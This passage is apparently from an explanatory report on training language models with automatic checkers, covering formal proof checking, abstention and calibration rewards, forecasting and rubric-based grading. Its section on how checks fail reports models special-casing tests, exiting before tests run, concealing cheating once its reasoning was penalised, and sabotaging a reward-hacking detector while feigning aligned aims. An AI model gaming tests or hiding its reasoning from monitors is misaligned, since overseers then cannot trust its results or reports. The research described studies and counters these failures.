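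The strongest example is recent. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to referee by reading. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

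- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In a separate check described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel then checked the nearly 1.5 million declarations the results use.

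The first and third grounds are about the question, so they need human judgement even when a program can check the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous in training, because the proof passes the check and earns the reward.

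A correct proof of the wrong theorem is a practical problem too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily think so. By contrast, for a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, Xena's author thought the proof's success was the best evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

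The kernel is also software and can have bugs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents have become very effective at finding them, and Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision, so con-leche alone would not be a fully independent check of Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis. The agreement of checkers that other people wrote greatly reduces this concern. Breitner (2026), who supervised Claude's work on con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

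Even a perfect check shows that something is true without explaining why. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long in its second version and relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Checking can also take a lot of computing power. Xena reports that an attempt to compile an earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory, and that compiling it succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores. A training run needs thousands of checks at every step, so its tasks have to be much smaller. Most questions people ask, in medicine or history for example, have no formal statement to check.

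### New abilities, or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to do anything it could not do before. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. As k grows, the original model should catch up with the trained one if training only makes correct answers more frequent, but not if training creates new abilities.

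Yue and colleagues found that, across maths, programming and visual tasks, trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The original models were already fairly likely to produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had concentrated the models on solutions they could already find, at the expense of some rarer ones.

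Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where in the text the gain from reinforcement learning arises. Their trained model solved 19.3% of AIME problems on one attempt, compared with 10.0% for the original. They then let the original model write, but substituted the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

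Each substitution alters everything that follows, so the change is larger than this makes it look. With the borrowed tokens, the answers became nearly twice as long. Choosing the right 4% also required running the trained model at every step. The fixed rules that the researchers tried, such as inserting the word "Wait", did not reproduce the benefit. The difference between solving a problem and failing may come mostly from a few well-placed decisions.

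On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can make a model reliable enough at simple steps to complete long chains of them that it never completed before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to the choice of problems. If a model never solves a problem, all its attempts score zero and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 will include a success less than 2% of the time. Starting with easier problems and working up should help the model begin to solve the harder ones.

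The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments that favour the sceptics mostly used small models and short runs on fixed sets of problems, which give a model little chance to build one skill on another. These experiments are good evidence about that kind of training but weaker evidence about current runs. The dispute also matters less for truthfulness than it might seem, because a user normally sees one answer. A model that finds the right answer on its first attempt instead of its fiftieth is a more useful source of facts, whether or not the ability is new. The dispute matters more for questions the model always gets wrong, because RLVR alone cannot correct those errors.

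### How the checks fail in training

The false pass in the worked example happens because the tests are incomplete. A developer can spot this problem when the model keeps improving on the tests used for the reward but not on a larger set kept out of training, as in the programming experiment of the previous section. More tests help, particularly if someone other than the author of the first set writes them, or if a program generates random inputs and compares the results with those of a trusted solution. The larger set has to stay out of training so that the developer can still detect the problem if it recurs.

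Wrong answer keys do a different kind of damage, because they reward errors. Suppose the key is wrong on a question the model usually gets right. If one of eight attempts makes the same error as the key, the other seven are marked wrong and that one gets +2.65, the strongest push possible in a group of eight. Such questions have a pass rate near zero even though most attempts agree on some other answer, and an expert can re-solve the questions that fit this pattern. Xiaomi's system discards questions on which all attempts fail. This removes a mislabelled question if the model never gives the key's wrong answer, but not if it occasionally does.

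A higher benchmark score may not mean that the training labels were correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on maths with rewards for wrong answers, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 24 points, compared with 29 for correct labels. Random rewards added 21 points. Models from other families gained little or nothing from wrong or random rewards, so almost any training of this kind probably brought out a habit the Qwen model already had. To check whether correct labels caused a gain, a developer should train a copy on random rewards and repeat the experiment on a model from another family.

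A checker can also reject right answers, for instance because the model wrote "one half" where the key has 0.5. Training then raises the score by teaching the model the expected format, without improving its reasoning. To test for this, the researchers in the study of transfer discussed below sorted a model's maths errors by type. Format errors made up only 1.8% of the original model's answers, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after training, so most of that gain came from better reasoning.

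In special-casing, the model passes the tests without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. GRPO can favour this strongly. Suppose that four of eight attempts try to solve a hard problem honestly and one succeeds, while the other four special-case the tests and all pass. Each pass gets +0.77 and each failure gets −1.29. The four shortcuts total +3.10 and the four honest attempts total −3.10, so the update discourages honest work even though one honest attempt succeeded.

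Models do learn to exploit flaws in these checkers. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned during training to make programs exit before the tests had run, in a way that the checker counted as success. The model often wrote about the trick in its reasoning, and a second model that read this reasoning caught the cheating far more often than one that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for such reasoning and optimised heavily, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Developers can therefore use the reasoning to find faults in a checker, but they risk losing this evidence if they train the model on it.

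Another way to detect special-casing is to set tasks that nobody can pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests to contradict the written instructions, so any pass violates those instructions. GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76% of the altered tasks in one version of the benchmark. Hiding the tests from the model and preventing it from editing them both reduce the opportunity to cheat. More capable agents may look for ways around the grading system itself, a problem discussed in the section on keeping human evaluators in charge.

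Learning to cheat on tests can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where they worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to share its developer's aims, though the training had rewarded neither. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool in 12% of cases. Ordinary RLHF on chat questions made it behave well in chat, but it still behaved badly when it worked as an agent.

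The experiment shows that a faulty checker can do more harm than letting through a few bad programs, but it made cheating unusually easy to learn, so it does not show how often ordinary training has this result. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. A plausible explanation for the third, odd as it seems, is that cheating with permission does not teach a model to break rules in general, as cheating against instructions does. The model still cheats, however, so a developer who wants correct programs still has to repair the tests.

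### Whether truthfulness carries over

Programs can't check the answers to most of what people ask a model, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would be much more useful if honesty and accuracy learned on maths carried over to other subjects. There is only limited evidence that they do.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of training. The researchers trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 questions each, varying only the type of question and the source of the reward. One copy learned maths with a checker, and another learned open-ended conversation with a reward model based on human preferences. A separate AI judge scored the conversation tests.

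| | Original model | Maths with a checker | Conversation with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Hard maths (AIME 2024–2026) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checked maths improved conversation, but much less than training on conversation did. That result measures judged quality, though, and a judge can prefer a wrong answer. The science row is better evidence about accuracy, because those answers are checked against a key. The maths-trained model did not improve at all on that test, so there is no sign that maths training made it more accurate in science. The conversation-trained model did better, but the test has only 198 questions, so its lead could be chance.

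In the maths rows, a reward model with no access to an answer key raised accuracy almost as much as the checker did, which weakens the case for checkers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good preference model has learned something about correctness. But their runs lasted only 60 rounds of training, and DeepSeek found that preference rewards encouraged reward hacking as training went on. The checker also did better on the hardest problems, where a reward model is most likely to reward a wrong answer. Approval and correctness can rise together early in training, so a short experiment may end before they diverge.

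DeepSeek reports that an early version of R1 answered 17.8% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly before its reasoning-focused training and 28.2% after it. But R1-Zero, which was not trained on the example conversations used to prepare that version, scored 30.3%. Much of the gain may therefore be accuracy that training on those examples had reduced and the later training restored.

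Truthfulness may also carry over less well than skill. Habits such as checking a calculation or considering a second approach are useful in many subjects, provided the model has the relevant knowledge. Being truthful also means not asserting what one does not know, and a pass-or-fail checker gives no credit for this. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so the model does best by always guessing, unless the developer changes the reward.

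## Rewarding a model for admitting that it does not know

Language models still state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a main reason is scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

Models start making factual errors while learning to imitate text, before they are trained with rewards. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but the benchmarks developers compete on discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.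 A model that always guesses will rank above one that knows the same facts but abstains when unsure. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

This argument identifies the best strategy for a test-taker. A trained model may not find that strategy, but the GRPO update from the previous section shows how it could. Suppose a model attempts an obscure question eight times, abstains seven times and guesses right once. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38, so the model becomes more likely to guess. If the guess had been wrong, all eight attempts would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing. Training therefore sometimes favours guessing over abstaining and never the reverse. Search tools don't remove the incentive, because when a search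 finds nothing, a wrong guess still scores no worse than abstaining.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Let a right answer earn +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

p − c(1 − p)

This is more than the 0 for abstaining only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

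| Penalty c | Answering pays above | Expected reward at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold into each question. For a threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t). (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) One model can then serve users with different needs, and a developer can check whether it follows the instruction. As the threshold rises, the model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of those right. At a threshold of 90%, at least 90% of its answers should be right.

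A developer can also reward the model for abstaining. If an abstention earns a reward of *a*, the threshold becomes (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers substantially without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses an extreme version of this reward. On short questions, the model gets 1 for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The threshold is therefore 100%: unless the model is certain, it can expect a higher reward for abstaining than for answering. After training, the model, Qwen3-8B, abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on 27.5% of those in the science test GPQA. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted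 rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while the number of right answers it gave overall fell by less than 15%. Abstaining on every question would have earned the full reward, so a longer training run might have produced more abstention.

All these thresholds assume an accurate checker. If the checker rejects 10% of right answers, even a model that is certain of its answer has an expected score of only 0.9 − 0.1c. With c = 9 that is 0, so the model gains nothing by answering any question. A developer who wants a harsh penalty therefore needs a more accurate checker than ordinary right-or-wrong training requires. A checker that accepts wrong answers rewards bluffing again.

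### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested the scheme with c = 1. They score a model by a weighted sum:

truthfulness = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × abstention rate − w₃ × hallucination rate

By default, w₁ and w₃ are 1 and w₂ is 0, so the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The training reward matches this score, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

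Suppose that two of eight attempts are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. GRPO gives each right answer +1.51, each abstention +0.30 and each wrong answer −0.90. An abstention scores above the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, so the 50% threshold applies to the model's success rate on that question. But the model can learn to abstain only if it already abstains in some attempts. This may be why *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* found that training on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning can help.

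The researchers, from the University of Virginia and Meta, trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They compared TruthRL with several other methods. One of these, R-Tuning, samples 256 answers to each training question. If none is right, it relabels the question "I don't know", and the model learns to imitate the labels. The table gives results for the larger model, Llama 3.1, which was given retrieved documents along with CRAG's test questions.

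| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Imitating right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% | 13.1 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the highest share of right answers and almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the argument about guessing. TruthRL's share of right answers was 3.7 points lower, but its share of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower. On a subset of very hard questions, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them wrong. Another language model graded the answers, but TruthRL's score stayed between 35.6 and 39.7 across three different graders.

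TruthRL's lead was less consistent without retrieved documents. For the smaller model, Qwen2.5, wrong answers across four benchmarks fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. R-Tuning scored slightly higher than TruthRL on two of the four benchmarks.

The usual objection to this kind of training is that it can make a model abstain too often, as happened with R-Tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of problems and solved 2.4%, although the original model could solve 83.0%. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. A likely reason is that TruthRL penalises abstention on questions the model usually gets right, while R-Tuning only trains the model to imitate a fixed label.

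Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 correspond to confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and the models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.1. The researchers regard this as too much abstention and recommend 0. But their truthfulness score counts one right answer as cancelling one wrong answer, which builds in a threshold of 50%. They also consider a weighting that adds half a point for each abstention, under which the model trained with +0.5 would score about 51.6 and the recommended one 49.2. How much abstention is too much depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a developer should assess that harm before choosing the penalty.

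Abstention can also limit what the model learns. A model that declines a question early in training no longer makes the attempts that might have taught it to answer. Starting with a small penalty for wrong answers and raising it once accuracy levels off could reduce this problem.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward for abstaining sets how confident the model must be before it answers, and this threshold is the same for every user unless each question states its own. If the model instead states how likely its answer is to be right, a doctor can require 95% and someone doing a crossword can accept 40%. These numbers are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

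A scoring rule turns a stated confidence q, and whether the answer was right, into a penalty. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when q equals the true probability p. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is a proper scoring rule. Its penalty is (q − a)², where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

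Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest at q = p.

Training on this penalty alone leaves a loophole. A model can give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding the ordinary reward for correctness:

reward = a − (q − a)²

expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

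An honest model sets q = p and earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% confidence and 0.20 by claiming certainty. A deliberately wrong answer earns at most 0.

Some proper rules fail here. The logarithmic rule has no upper limit on its penalty, and an honest answer with an even chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.69. Adding the expected 0.5 for correctness gives a total of −0.19, so the deliberately wrong answer again scores higher.

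Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked information it needed. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. They also trained a separate classifier to predict when the ordinary RLVR model was right.

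| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward reduced the average gap to 3 percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other tests, the gap was still 21 points. That is smaller than before training, and much smaller than with the right-or-wrong reward, but still too large for a user to rely on a stated 80%. A developer should measure calibration on subjects left out of training, because the figure for familiar questions can be misleading.

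A model can also have a small calibration error when its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have a calibration error near 0 and an average Brier penalty of 0.24. The trained model's penalty was 0.21, only slightly better. Given one right and one wrong HotpotQA answer, it was more confident in the right one about 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A developer therefore needs to measure how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, as well as calibration error.

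A developer can test a model for overconfidence without knowing the correct answers by asking it the same question several times and adding up the average confidence it gives to each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but went above it on unfamiliar tests.

Researchers are still refining the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier penalty but also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the penalty with a reward based on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is.

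### Letting events supply the answer

The same scoring works for questions about the future. The developer asks the model for the probability of an event, waits for the outcome and then computes the reward. Nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast, so a persuasive argument cannot raise its score.

Most training avoids the wait by using events that have already happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions, each with news articles published before the prediction date. The best system combined seven training runs and reached an average Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, better than much larger leading models of the time. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. In simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket, the system made $52, a return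 of 10%. A profit that small could be luck, so the Brier score is the better evidence.

When a model is trained to forecast past events, it may have read about the outcomes in its original training text. It can then earn the reward by remembering, and its forecasts will look better than they are. Restricting the supplied articles by date doesn't prevent this. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that developers report when the model's training text ends and test the model on questions that were still open during training.

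*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training system that avoids the leak by asking about events that have not happened yet. It writes questions from public online sources, collects forecasts, looks up each outcome on a scheduled date and only then assigns the reward. If a question takes a year to resolve, the developer may have replaced the model before the reward arrives, so live training favours events in the near future.

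Outcomes are also noisy. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.16, and one who says 100% has an expected penalty of 0.20. Yet the overconfident forecaster gets the better score four times out of five. The honest forecaster's average lead reaches two standard errors only after about 64 such independent questions, and it takes more if the questions depend on each other, as they do when many concern the same election.

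Even with enough questions, the outcome of a single forecast is weak evidence about the reasoning behind it. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a forecast can be right by luck or wrong despite being well supported. The survey adds that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises that outcome.

### How often leading models guess

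The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without search or other tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

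wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

When a model fails to answer a question correctly, it may give a wrong answer, give a partial one or abstain. The share of these failures that were wrong answers varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. The figures for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

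| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. The later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The scores measure how models behave, so they don't show whether any of the companies trained with a reward like TruthRL's.

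The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right, not among all questions. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, 6 wrong and abstains on 4, while another gets 40 right, 6 wrong and abstains on 54. Both give six wrong answers, but the first has a rate of 60% (6 of 10) and the second 10% (6 of 60). A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, the best possible.

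Claude Fable 5.2 is a real example, with the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, like TruthRL's truthfulness score. The model therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which puts its hallucination rate at roughly 57%, near the top of the range, even though it answered most questions correctly.

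Artificial Analysis now includes the test in its main ranking of models, which partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy 10% of the weight in the ranking and one minus the hallucination rate 5%. With these weights, a model's ranking score can fall when it learns more answers. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 5% of the questions, all of them ones it now declines, its accuracy would rise to 84%. Its wrong answers would still be 12% of the total, but its hallucination rate would rise to 75%, because that rate counts only the questions it doesn't answer correctly. It would gain 0.5 points in the ranking for accuracy and lose about 0.9 for hallucination. The net score avoids this problem because a new right answer always raises it.

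## Grading open-ended answers with learned checkers and rubrics

Conventional programs can't check most answers in law, medicine or research, or decide whether an essay's argument is sound. Developers who want to reward correct answers in these areas usually use another language model as the checker. Some checkers compare the answer with an expert's, some use a list of points that a good answer should contain, and some rely only on what they learned in training. The less reference material a checker has, the more the reward depends on how convincing the answer sounds, so training may favor persuasive answers over correct ones, as it can when the reward is human approval.

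### Comparing an answer with an expert's

Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, the published version of their paper on exam questions, use a language model to decide whether an answer means the same as an expert's reference answer. The checker sees the question, the reference and the last line of the model's answer, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The reward is the checker's confidence in a match:

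reward = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

The questions come from ExamQA, a collection of 638,000 college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects. The researchers removed the multiple-choice options, so the model had to write its own answer. They collected 160,000 answers that a model had produced during training and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model mark each one against the reference answer. They then trained the checker, a 7-billion-parameter model, to reproduce those marks.

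After training with this checker, another 7-billion-parameter model got 31.2% of the test questions right, compared with 15.0% before training and 24.2% after training with exact matching. Part of the gain came from using the checker's confidence as the reward; plain 0-or-1 verdicts from the same checker gave 27.3%. When a 7-billion-parameter model without this preparation did the checking, accuracy fell from 15.0% to 10.9%. The researchers think small models give low probabilities even to answers they would mark as right.

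The references in this experiment average about four words, and deciding whether two short phrases mean the same thing is much easier than deciding whether a claim is true. The 72-billion-parameter model that labelled the checker's training data also graded the final test, so the results would not reveal an error it made in both roles. Its grades did agree closely with people's on a sample of 500 answers. The only other human judgement comes from the experts who wrote the references, and answers that match their mistakes still earn reward.

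*Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference answer but does not use a second model as a checker. The model reasons about the question, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer. If only the exact reference answer counts as correct, this reward equals the average reward from a perfect 0-or-1 checker. For example, reasoning that leads to the reference answer 70% of the time would get 0.7 on average under either method. The method matched or beat checker-based training on maths tests and on general tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

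This reward doesn't use a separate judge that the model could fool, but it depends on wording. If the reference is "iron deficiency" and the model's reasoning leads it to write "low iron" 90% of the time, the reward is at most 0.1. The method should therefore work better for short answers with one usual wording than for legal advice or essays, where two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common.

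### Rubrics

For longer answers, developers often replace the reference answer with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written for one question. A judge model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the share of available points the answer earns. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to do about a headache.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol as the usual first choice | 5 |
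| Warns against both ibuprofen and aspirin | 4 |
| Explains when a headache needs urgent care | 3 |

One answer covers all three points in a sentence each, then falsely adds that paracetamol is safe at any dose. An overdose can destroy the liver, but the answer still scores 12 out of 12, for a reward of 1. Another answer contains no errors but covers only the first two points. It scores 9 out of 12, for a reward of 0.75, so training favours the dangerous answer.

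A penalty can fix this if the author of the rubric foresees the mistake. In the formula that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, an answer earns a penalty's weight by avoiding the fault:

reward = (weights of criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

If the rubric deducts 4 points for calling paracetamol safe at any dose, the false answer scores 12/16 (0.75) and the accurate one scores 13/16 (0.81). But a rubric can't include a penalty for every false claim a model might make.

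Rubrics can still work better than overall scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared them with a judge that rates the whole answer on a fixed scale. Their best rubric method scored up to 28% higher, in relative terms, on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a test of health answers. It also matched or beat rewards based on expert-written references. People use their judgement when they choose a rubric's criteria and weights, but in RubricHub, a widely used collection, language models write them.

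*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, instead takes its criteria from people's written comments. More than 7,000 people had commented on pairs of answers to 40,821 prompts. A language model turned the comments into yes-or-no judgements, such as "accuracy of information: yes", and had to cite the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a judgement only if the other people who commented on the same answer had raised a similar point, which cut the number of judgements from 1.2 million to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of those kept, and the majority agreed with the extracted judgement 88.9% of the time.

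A reward model trained on these judgements scored 81.4% on JudgeBench, which mostly tests whether a judge can recognise the correct answer, and led the public ranking in September 2025. It has evidently learned something about correctness. But "accuracy: yes" means only that the commenters found the answer accurate. If they all missed the same error, filtering for agreement would keep it, as averaging ordinary ratings does.

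### A judge trained on problems with known answers

Another approach is to train a model to judge answers on tasks where its verdicts can be checked, then use it on tasks where they can't. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, call their version RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. The judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a score.

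To improve a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers collected its answers to hard maths and physics problems, and a much larger model marked each answer right or wrong. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 18,774 of these examples, giving it a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the mark. The judge then scored the small model's answers to 3,000 maths problems without using reference answers.

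| Source of the reward | Average on five maths competitions |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.1% |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, not trained to judge | 41.9% |
| The same judge after training | 43.4% |
| A judge trained in the same way and given the reference answers | 43.2% |

The reference answers made almost no difference, probably because a model of that size can solve many of these problems itself. Training the judge helped only in some cases. Judges trained on other models' answers did no better than the untrained judge, and a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained on its own answers did slightly worse than an untrained one of the same size. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* concludes that the judge has to be substantially more capable than the model it trains, so a developer training the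 most capable model in existence has no suitable judge.

The researchers also have not yet tested the most important step, which is whether skill at judging maths carries over to judging medical advice, where human judgement enters only through what the judge absorbed in its earlier training. On open-ended chat, they used an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge that compared pairs of answers from a copy of itself. After training, the copy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, rose from 39.2% to 49.2%, but another language model picked the winners. The researchers expect a trained judge to do better.

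### A critic that looks for the failure

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, brings back outside evidence. It treats an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion, so a single failure makes the answer incorrect. Checking every criterion takes a lot of work, and for a complicated program it is impossible. RLAC therefore trains a second model, the critic, to name the one criterion that the answer is most likely to fail.

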